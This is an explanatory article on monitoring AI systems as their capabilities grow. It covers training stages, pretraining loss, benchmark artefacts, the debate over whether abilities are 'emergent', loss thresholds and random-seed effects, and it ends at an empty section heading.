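# Monitoring AI systems as their capabilities grow: what it requires and what it can detect

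## What it means to monitor an AI system as it gains ability

Monitoring an AI system means measuring it repeatedly, during and after development, to find out what abilities it has gained. This matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Developers train these models on data rather than programming each ability, then experiment on them to learn what they can do, so an ability can exist for some time before anyone knows of it. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, defines monitorability as the capacity to observe, understand and predict a model's behaviour in order to identify advanced capabilities and unsafe effects, and to intervene before they occur. Under this definition, even a complete record of a model's behaviour is not enough unless someone reads it in time to intervene.

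### How developers make a model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. In pretraining, the developer exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one, and after each batch of predictions the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

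Post-training refines the base model, now mainly through reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good results and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

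The stages of training are no longer clearly separate. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 family of open models, describes a "mid-training" stage in which the developers increased the amount of text the model could take in at once and added worked chains of reasoning to the data. They found that adding this reasoning data early raised the level of performance that later reinforcement learning (RL) could reach. An ability that appears during RL may therefore come partly from training done some weeks earlier.

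During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. The training software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) stores both the weights and the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to calculate its next adjustment. The developer can use both to resume training from that point, but needs only the weights to load and test the saved model. A training run therefore produces a series of models that the developer can compare. The series may not include the final model, however, because developers can merge several checkpoints into one, as the Ling developers did with mid-training checkpoints.

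### Loss and benchmark scores

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text. For a held-out text of N tokens, one that the model did not see in training, it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token in light of the tokens before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. At a probability of one quarter the loss is 1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, 2 and 4 in these cases, which one can read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Log-perplexity and loss are thus the same number, and lower is better.

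*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent, because a token predicted with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so better predictions make shorter files. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. A model can therefore gain a good deal of practical ability while its pretraining loss does not change.

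A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. The score has to be compared with what guessing would achieve, which is 25% on questions with four options and close to zero on open-ended arithmetic. Loss can improve from one model to the next while the score stays near the level of guessing. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) found this in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* when they computed the loss on the correct answers for six tasks on which small models scored near that level.

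### Three axes of growth

"The model got better" can refer to three different comparisons. The first is between models of different sizes. Researchers train or collect a family of models, then plot each model's score against its number of parameters (essentially, its weights) or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Wei and colleagues used compute for their main plots but warned that no single number adequately measures scale. For example, two of the models they studied, Chinchilla and Gopher, used similar compute, but Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters, so they are far apart only when plotted by parameters.

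Another comparison follows a single model through its training run, checkpoint by checkpoint. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities arise sharply during training, and also across model sizes, even when measured by the probability of the correct token, which can vary smoothly. The timing differs between runs that differ only in their random starting weights, and larger models acquire the abilities sooner only on average. Averaging many models of each size can therefore produce a gentle slope across sizes, even if the ability jumps in every run. Usually only one model of each size is trained, because large runs are expensive, so the size at which a jump appears depends partly on chance.

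The public sees AI progress plotted against calendar time, which mixes several causes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the loss of OpenAI's base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, against their release dates. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and the research of those two years then reached its models all at once. The commenter calls this the hypothesis to beat but does not claim to have established it. If it is right, loss fell faster because of accumulated research, and the same progress could look steady when plotted against the compute and research that produced it.

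Ability can also increase over time while pretraining loss stays the same. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) compared open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score inferred from many benchmarks. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores rose 52% as fast as at the overall open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This supports the objection the paper was testing, that post-training keeps adding ability when loss does not change, at least for open models.

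Users may notice a jump in ability that no measure shows. The programmer Willison (2026) described two models from late 2025 as an inflection point, where incremental gains crossed "an invisible capability line" and the models could handle much harder coding problems. The index from the research group Epoch AI shows nothing unusual for those months. Its record score rose from about 145 to 159 between March 2025 and March 2026 in eight steps, none larger than 2.8 points, and the two steps in November and December 2025 were of ordinary size. Willison may well be right about how useful the models were, because people can start to rely on a tool once it fails a little less often.

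### The dispute over the word "emergent"

Much of the vocabulary for sudden ability comes from a survey by Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones could not have predicted it. On a plot against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. The general idea came from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" held that new properties appear at each level of complexity. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, counts more than 5,500 citations of the survey. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still uses the survey's definition, though it also reports the claim that the jumps are artefacts of the metric.

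Three-digit addition is a standard example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. We can't tell from these results how steeply accuracy rose between 13 and 175 billion, because they include no models between those sizes. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) makes this limitation explicit by defining emergence for a particular combination of model family, task, metric and prompt, and only across the sizes compared. Thresholds can also change. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues cite, further training on written instructions harmed models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design.

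*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) objects to this use of "emergence" altogether. In physics and biology, it argues, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a new, simpler description is enough to predict it. For example, an engineer can describe a fluid by its pressure and total mass without tracking the position of every molecule. The reorganisation need not be abrupt. The counterpart in a language model would be a compact internal mechanism that explains a behaviour without reference to individual weights. Evidence for such a mechanism could include compressed representations that the network actually uses, or success on tasks of a different kind from those it trained on.

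They also apply a stricter standard to language models than to crystals or gases. A crystal's properties arise from simple parts under simple rules ("knowledge-out"), whereas a language model is trained on vast amounts of structured human text ("knowledge-in"), which may simply have programmed the behaviour in. A sharp rise in the score is not enough to show emergence, because a program that works only once its last component is in place also improves abruptly, and they do not count that as emergence.

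Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt this criterion and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested against the criterion. By contrast, the philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that a trained network's abilities are emergent in the same sense as other complex natural phenomena, because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) comes close to reconciling the two usages by describing emergence as the formation of a structure inside the model, which is observed as a change in ability.

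Krakauer and colleagues' use of "emergent" is closer to its use in other sciences. For monitoring, though, an ability that appears without warning is a problem whatever its cause. A working definition can keep the 2022 definition's focus on prediction and drop its reference to model size: an emergent ability is one that weaker models lack, stronger models have, and the weaker models' scores did not predict. Internal structure still matters because, if it forms before the score changes, someone who can observe it has a warning.

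### Passive and active monitoring

Yampolskiy distinguishes passive monitoring, which observes and records a system without intervening, from active monitoring, which interacts with the system to learn more or to influence it. For example, logging the loss during pretraining is passive, while loading a checkpoint and testing it is active.

Passive records take little effort to collect and cover many abilities. Loss reflects progress on anything the held-out text contains, but a fall of 0.05 does not show which ability improved. An active test can identify a specific ability, but only if somebody thought to test for it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that researchers probably do not know the full range of tasks a model can perform when prompted. The result also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and extra training that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. For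 example, asking a model to write out its intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models of about 100 billion parameters, so a tester who rejected the technique after trying it on small models would have underrated the large ones.

### What a useful monitor must supply

A useful monitor supplies four things: a quantity to track, a rule for raising an alarm, enough lead time, and someone able to act.

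The quantity being tracked has to mean the same thing each time it is measured. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so OpenAI computed all its figures on a single held-out set from its own code.

The alarm rule has to allow for noise. If a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the alarm is set at 30 correct answers, a model that guesses will trigger it about one time in seven. Over ten checkpoints, guessing would trigger at least one false alarm about four times in five. A higher threshold makes false alarms less likely but delays the true alarm.

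Lead time is the interval between the warning and the arrival of the ability, and it can be zero. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored no better than chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Then PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without the changes they had suggested. Anyone watching only that score would have had no warning. Yampolskiy argues that reliable advance warning is impossible for some abilities. When there is a warning, its value depends on how long the response takes. Two weeks is too short for a company that needs three to run its tests and reach a decision.

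Acting on an alarm can mean pausing a run, restricting access to a model or postponing its release. Pachocki has proposed that developers commit to limits based partly on loss. All of this requires authority over the model as well as access to the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about models that companies use only internally, so the people who can respond to an early alarm are mostly the developer's own staff.

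## How steady improvement can look like a sudden jump

A score can jump from one model to the next even if nothing in the models changed suddenly. Such a jump is a measurement artefact, caused by the metric, the test set or the choice of models. In their survey, Wei and colleagues warned that marking a long answer as simply right or wrong can make many small gains look like one large one. They thought this was at best a partial explanation, because abilities also appeared abruptly on classification tasks, where a model only has to choose among given options. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed a mathematical model of this effect, extended it to multiple-choice tests and checked its predictions.

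### From single tokens to whole answers

Their model starts from scaling laws, the observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters, they suppose an average loss per token of

loss(N) = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N increases. The formula is only an illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Because loss is a negative log-probability, the probability of the correct token is p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1.

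Suppose that a test asks for an answer of L tokens and gives one mark if every token is right and none otherwise. This metric is exact match. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one token does not change the chance of a mistake on another, the probability of a perfect answer is

p × p × … × p = p^L.

If a model gets each token right with probability p, it produces a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts when p is 0.5. It succeeds 3% of the time when p is 0.7, 35% when p is 0.9, and 82% when p is 0.98. Raising p by one percentage point adds 0.02 percentage points to the success rate when p is 0.5, and nearly 10 when p is close to 1. As p rises steadily, the success rate therefore stays nearly flat for a long time and then climbs steeply.

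Scoring a model by the number of tokens it gets wrong gives a different curve. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which is a straight line in p. Schaeffer and colleagues use a version of this called token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

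Multiple-choice marking also has a threshold. The model gets the mark only if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. If the most likely wrong option has a probability of 0.32, a rise from 0.30 to 0.34 on the correct option changes the mark from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a test shows only whether a continuous hidden score has passed a cut-off. A whole benchmark's score jumps only if many questions pass their cut-offs at about the same model size. If those sizes vary widely, the average rises gradually.

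Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but they keep the assumption because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The assumption matters a good deal. A model could get half of all tokens right by answering half the questions perfectly and getting every token wrong in the rest. On ten-token answers it would score 50% by exact match, not the 0.1% expected if errors were independent. The more errors cluster in particular answers, the closer exact match comes to per-token accuracy, and the less of a sudden jump compounding can explain.

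### Three-digit addition

The best-known example is the three-digit addition scores of GPT-3 models, which were 1%, 8% and 80%. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described the graph of these scores as a "hockey stick" in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. The sum of two three-digit numbers has three or four digits. If we treat it as four and assume independent errors, the accuracy on each digit is the fourth root of the accuracy on the whole sum, or about 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95.

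Guessing would get one digit in ten right, so on this reading the smallest of the three models was well above chance on single digits. Per-digit accuracy was 0.22 higher in the second model, which was roughly twice as large, and another 0.41 higher in the third, which was larger by almost four more doublings. For each doubling in size, per-digit accuracy therefore rose more slowly after 13 billion parameters than before, while whole-sum accuracy rose three times as fast as before.

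The gap between the last two model sizes, 13 and 175 billion parameters, also makes the improvement look more sudden. The table fills this gap with hypothetical models, assuming that per-digit accuracy rises by the same amount each time the number of parameters doubles.

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy per digit | Whole sum correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.32 | 1% (reported) |
| 13 | 0.53 | 8% (reported) |
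| 26 | 0.64 | 17% (hypothetical) |
| 52 | 0.75 | 32% (hypothetical) |
| 104 | 0.86 | 55% (hypothetical) |
| 175 | 0.95 | 80% (reported) |

With the three extra models, the curve is still steep but no longer looks like a switch.

This calculation shows that the reported scores are compatible with steady progress on single digits, but not that such progress took place, because one can take the fourth root of any set of scores. The first figure, 0.32, is also only an upper limit. Ganguli and colleagues report accuracy below 1% for every model under 6 billion parameters, so the single-digit accuracy of those models may have been lower.

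The power law allows a slightly harder test, which is to predict the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy from the two smaller models. Since exact-match accuracy is e^(−L·loss), its negative logarithm should also follow a power law in model size, whatever the value of L. That logarithm falls from 4.6 at 6 billion parameters to 2.5 at 13 billion. Extending the same power law to 175 billion gives 0.34, or an accuracy of 72%, against the 80% reported. Someone who had the two smaller models and the right formula could have expected a large rise but not its exact size, because the forecast is 56% if the smallest model's true score was 2%, and 81% if it was 0.5%.

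### Small tests, guessing and changed prompts

That forecast depends on measuring very low scores accurately, which requires a large test. A model with a true success rate of q fails all n questions of a test with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A score of zero on 100 questions is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and a score of zero on 1,000 questions with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

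Exact-match rates are often this low when an answer has several parts, because every part has to be right. A model that gets 30% of digits right will get all the digits of a five-digit answer right only 0.24% of the time. A tester who asks it 100 questions will see no correct answers about 78% of the time, and would need to ask some 1,200 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Marking each digit separately would reveal the ability from the same 100 answers, since about 150 of their 500 digits would be right.

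Guessing gives multiple-choice scores a floor above zero. If a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is 0.25 + 0.75k. A model that knows 4% of the answers therefore scores 28% on average. On a 100-question test, chance moves the score by about 4 points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish this model from one that knows nothing. Separating them with reasonable confidence would take roughly 800 questions. On an open-ended test with no credit for guessing, a model that knows 4% of the answers would almost certainly get at least one of 100 questions right.

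Whether a jump in scores had an early warning can depend on how researchers interpret scores near chance. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, on which guessing would score about 25%. Google DeepMind's Gopher models scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues call the lower scores "a little better than chance", while Wei and colleagues say that models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. Corrected for guessing, the scores rose from at most 7% to 47%. That rise is large under either interpretation, but the smaller models' scores give a usable early signal only if the few points above 25% are real.

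An average score can also stay flat while the scores behind it change. If small models improve from 30% to 40% on the easy questions but fall from 20% to 10% on the hard ones, which may contain tempting wrong answers, the overall score remains 25%. When larger models begin to improve on the hard questions too, the average rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends checking whether a claimed jump still appears when the questions are split by difficulty.

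Changes in the testing procedure can also create false jumps. If a tester gives an older model only the question and gives a newer model the question with several worked examples, the difference between their scores includes the effect of the examples.

Marking rules can have equally large effects. The BLEU metric normally compares runs of up to four words in a model's answer with those in a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no run of four. A model that progressed from correct three-word answers to correct four-word answers would go from zero to the maximum score. When a prompt or marking rule changes, testers have to rerun older models under the new one before comparing scores.

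### The experiments behind the "mirage"

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers after seeing two worked examples. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits, measured by exact match, showed the familiar jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. Only the change in scoring can explain the difference between the two curves.

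They also generated more test questions. With the larger test, every model scored above chance even by exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L predicts. This is good evidence that the smaller models had some arithmetic ability that earlier tests were too small to detect. It is weaker evidence that the ability grew smoothly, because only four models were tested and the two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, so the ability could have jumped somewhere between them.

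For model families they could not query, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They used an "emergence score" that divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes, so it is high when most of the change comes at once. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed signs of emergence. In a hand-annotated list of claimed abilities, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. However, that percentage does not account for how often each metric was used. If most tasks used those two, most claimed abilities would appear under them whatever the cause.

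Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some will look emergent by chance. They give figures of at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and put the number of combinations at around a million, though those figures multiply to about 88,000. Even at the lower number, if one curve in a thousand looked abrupt by chance, there would be 88 such curves.

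A more direct test used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were available. On some tasks, LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped. When the researchers rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options, the jumps disappeared.

But a better Brier score does not always mean that a model is better at the task, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) cautions. Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives the correct option a probability of 0.25 and one wrong option the remaining 0.75. Its squared error, summed over the four options, is 1.125. If it instead gives each option 0.25, the error falls to 0.75, although the model is no more likely to pick the right answer when sampling from its probabilities. Part of a smooth Brier curve may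 therefore come from models becoming less confident in wrong answers before they learn the right ones. That might still be a useful early signal, but it does not directly measure the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced apparent jumps in small image networks. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten digits also improved gradually when scored one digit at a time, but seemed to jump when an answer counted only if six, eight or ten digits were all correct. The choice of metric alone can therefore create an apparent jump. Finding out whether it caused a particular jump in a language model requires examining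 that model's outputs.

### When only the whole task counts

In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues write that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, but that their results do not mean language models cannot have emergent abilities. The experiments support this claim, which is narrower than Schaeffer's statement to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Some abilities stay abrupt even under continuous metrics. Du and colleagues found that scores on two exam benchmarks rose above chance only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures.

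A jump can matter even when compounding fully explains it. The 175-billion-parameter model got 80% of the sums right, and someone who needs correct sums has little use for a model that only gets most of the digits right. Partial success is also of little use in many harmful tasks. A cyberattack that requires fifty steps in a row without a mistake succeeds 8% of the time at 95% reliability per step and 61% of the time at 99%. A gradual improvement in the model can therefore make the attack almost eight times as likely to succeed. Per-step accuracy is better for anticipating that increase, although exact match better measures the danger itself.

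Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the same formula to find how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the length at which the whole task succeeds with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

Suppose a model has probability p of getting each step of a task right, independently of the other steps, and a single error fails the task. The longest task it can complete at least half the time is about 7 steps at p = 0.9, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 steps at 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes this length ten times greater, but improves the model's score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

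In practice the forecast is only approximate, because errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that listed a number for each word, then asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as words arrived one at a time. The models had all the information and instructions they needed, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth word without a mistake.

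Accuracy on each step also declined as the task went on, so measuring only the first step would have overestimated success on the whole task. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier steps, the models made more errors later, which shows that the models' own mistakes were part of the cause of the decline. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in this way. They could also do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. This large gain in capability came from a change in how the model works through the task rather than from the metric.

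A smooth measure may also be hard to find. Partial credit is easy to define for a sum because the correct digits are known. A long programming or hacking task may have many routes to success, so a tester has to decide which intermediate results count as progress. If those results turn out not to be needed, a smooth rise in partial credit may be weak evidence of progress toward completing the whole task.

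Finally, an attacker may not need a high success rate to do harm. If each of the fifty steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack works about once in 200 attempts. A tester who runs it 100 times has a 60% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts cheaply and without being stopped is almost certain to succeed at least once.

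## Evidence that some abilities do arrive abruptly

If every abrupt jump in ability were caused by the choice of metric, a continuous score of the same outputs would always improve gradually. Du and colleagues tested this on models they trained, plotting scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. This choice matters because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less.

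### Scores that stay at chance until loss falls far enough

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and a model with 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion. All three used the same architecture, mixture of English and Chinese text, and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. On each benchmark, scores plotted against loss fell on the same curve for all three models, whereas scores plotted against compute fell on separate curves for most benchmarks. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and each trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, also followed common curves against loss.

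Scores improved from the start on eight of the benchmarks, which cover trivia, reading comprehension, common sense and the meaning of pronouns. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the math word problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Scores on these stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, a perplexity of about 9, and then began to rise. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on them. Noise is unlikely to explain the flat stretch on MMLU, because the test has 14,042 questions and a model that guesses will score within one percentage point of 25% more than 95% of the time.

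Because multiple-choice marking can hide gradual progress, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the average probability that the model gave to the correct option. If the models had been slowly learning the answers, this probability would have risen before accuracy did. It began to rise at the same loss. They also used the Brier score,

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²,

where N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. The models' Brier scores did improve before loss reached 2.2, but until then they were no better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability.

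Du and colleagues use the same baseline to reinterpret the LaMDA results, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. In that case, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks shown, and only the largest model would have done better than guessing. This is a conjecture about another team's graph, so it carries less weight than Du and colleagues' own measurements.

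Du and colleagues found that scores stay flat until loss falls past a threshold, then climb gradually as loss falls further. Someone extrapolating from the flat part would get no warning of the rise, but would have some time between the first sign of the ability and a high score. Du and colleagues did not apply continuous metrics to the two mathematics benchmarks, which give credit only for a correct final answer, so compounding errors could still explain why scores on those benchmarks start rising late.

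A threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where N is now the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. If an ability appears at loss η, setting L(N) = η gives the size at which it appears:

N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Training on more or better text lowers the loss of a model of any given size, so the ability appears in smaller models. This would explain why LLaMA-13B beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, since it was trained on more tokens, though with less compute.

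### Does the same loss mean the same abilities?

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) provided earlier evidence that loss matters more than size. The researchers studied checkpoints of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench followed perplexity closely, and the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. However, when the researchers generated passages to which a small model assigned higher probability than a large one did, models with the same overall perplexity assigned these passages different probabilities.

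Xia and colleagues disagree with Du and colleagues about whether abilities arrive abruptly. When Xia and colleagues compared the final models, six of their tasks looked emergent, with accuracy rising steeply once perplexity fell below 8. But when they followed each model through training, accuracy on the same tasks grew gradually. The tests may have been too small to show a bend in the curve, since each had fewer than 1,000 questions and scores fluctuated a lot between checkpoints.

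Du and colleagues also object to one of the measures behind the smooth picture, the perplexity of the correct option. It falls as a model gets better at predicting text in general, and so does the perplexity of the wrong options. To answer correctly, a model has to tell them apart. In the OPT models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between correct and wrong options began to widen at a perplexity of about 8, which fits a threshold better than steady progress. (The similarity between 8 and Du's 9 means little, because the two teams used different texts and tokenizers.)

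Later work supports the link between loss and ability within a family of similar models, but not across designs. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested small models on recalling sequences from earlier in their input. Larger models acquired one recall ability after fewer training examples, but all the models acquired it at nearly the same loss, except the smallest, whose loss was slightly higher. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) studied models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many large models now do. Adding parameters kept reducing pretraining loss, but beyond a certain size it made mathematical reasoning worse. A developer who changes the architecture therefore can't assume that an old loss threshold still applies.

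The threshold on MMLU might also reflect the format of the test. The standard prompt lists four options and asks for a letter. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes both this prompt and a cloze prompt, which leaves out the list and measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) reports that a 1.6-billion-parameter model's cloze scores on an Arabic version of MMLU rose steadily during training. Perhaps Du's models learned some of the answers before they learned to match them to letters. But their scores improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar prompt format, and the mathematics benchmarks don't involve letters. Du and colleagues think the benchmarks differ because some are harder. Rescoring their checkpoints with cloze prompts would directly test whether the format matters.

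### When the outcome depends on the random seed

All these comparisons treat a model's size or loss as if it determined the result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026) by repeating the same training run many times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle the longer sums and a group that could not, with few in between. As model size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both rose gradually.

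If researchers train only one model of each size, this gradual change can look like a jump. In the table's made-up example, a successful run scores 90% and a failed run scores zero.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 8 | 80% | 72% | 90% |
| 16 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

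Someone who trains one model of each size has a 65% chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 90%, though the size at which it occurs will vary. About a third of the time, the score will fall at least once as size increases. Averaging a few runs helps only a little, since with three runs the average can only be 0, 30, 60 or 90%.

Even an average over many seeds can jump if the success rate changes quickly between the settings tested. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. A model could learn the correct grammatical rule or the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. Average accuracy on sentences where the shortcut fails rose from near zero to about 80% when one type of informative sentence reached 10% of the relevant training data. At that point, some models still scored about zero, while others scored between 80% and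 100%.

Exact match could have created the two groups in the addition experiment by dividing a continuous range of models at an arbitrary cut-off. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues found the token in each answer on which the model had the highest loss, and averaged these highest losses over all the answers:

error = (1/|X|) · Σₓ maxᵢ L(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where X is the set of test sequences and L is the loss on token i given the correct tokens before it. They used the maximum because an average would hide a rare mistake. If a model gives one digit of a 40-digit answer a probability of 0.01 and is certain of the rest, its average loss is only 0.12, but its maximum loss is 4.6.

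This metric has no cut-off. If no token's loss changes by more than 0.1, the score can't change by more than 0.1, so the metric wouldn't split a continuous range of models into two groups. The researchers still found two groups at the sizes where accuracy had shown two, so the cut-off alone can't explain them. On a second task, counting, the failed runs were more spread out under this metric, which suggests that exact match exaggerates the separation in some cases.

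Size still mattered, because no two-layer model succeeded on the addition task, while some three-layer models did. The task therefore had a minimum model size, but it was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded. A monitor that waits for a typical run to succeed will miss the point at which success first becomes possible. If only one run in ten succeeds, a developer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

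Zhao and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that needed less compute, using real language models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer in Qwen2.5 models with random ones, then continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the 80 versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25% or above. The split remained when the researchers measured loss on the answers, while the models' overall training loss formed a single smooth distribution. But 25% is the score for guessing, so the experiment mainly shows which models learned to reply in the right format.

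### From small models to frontier models

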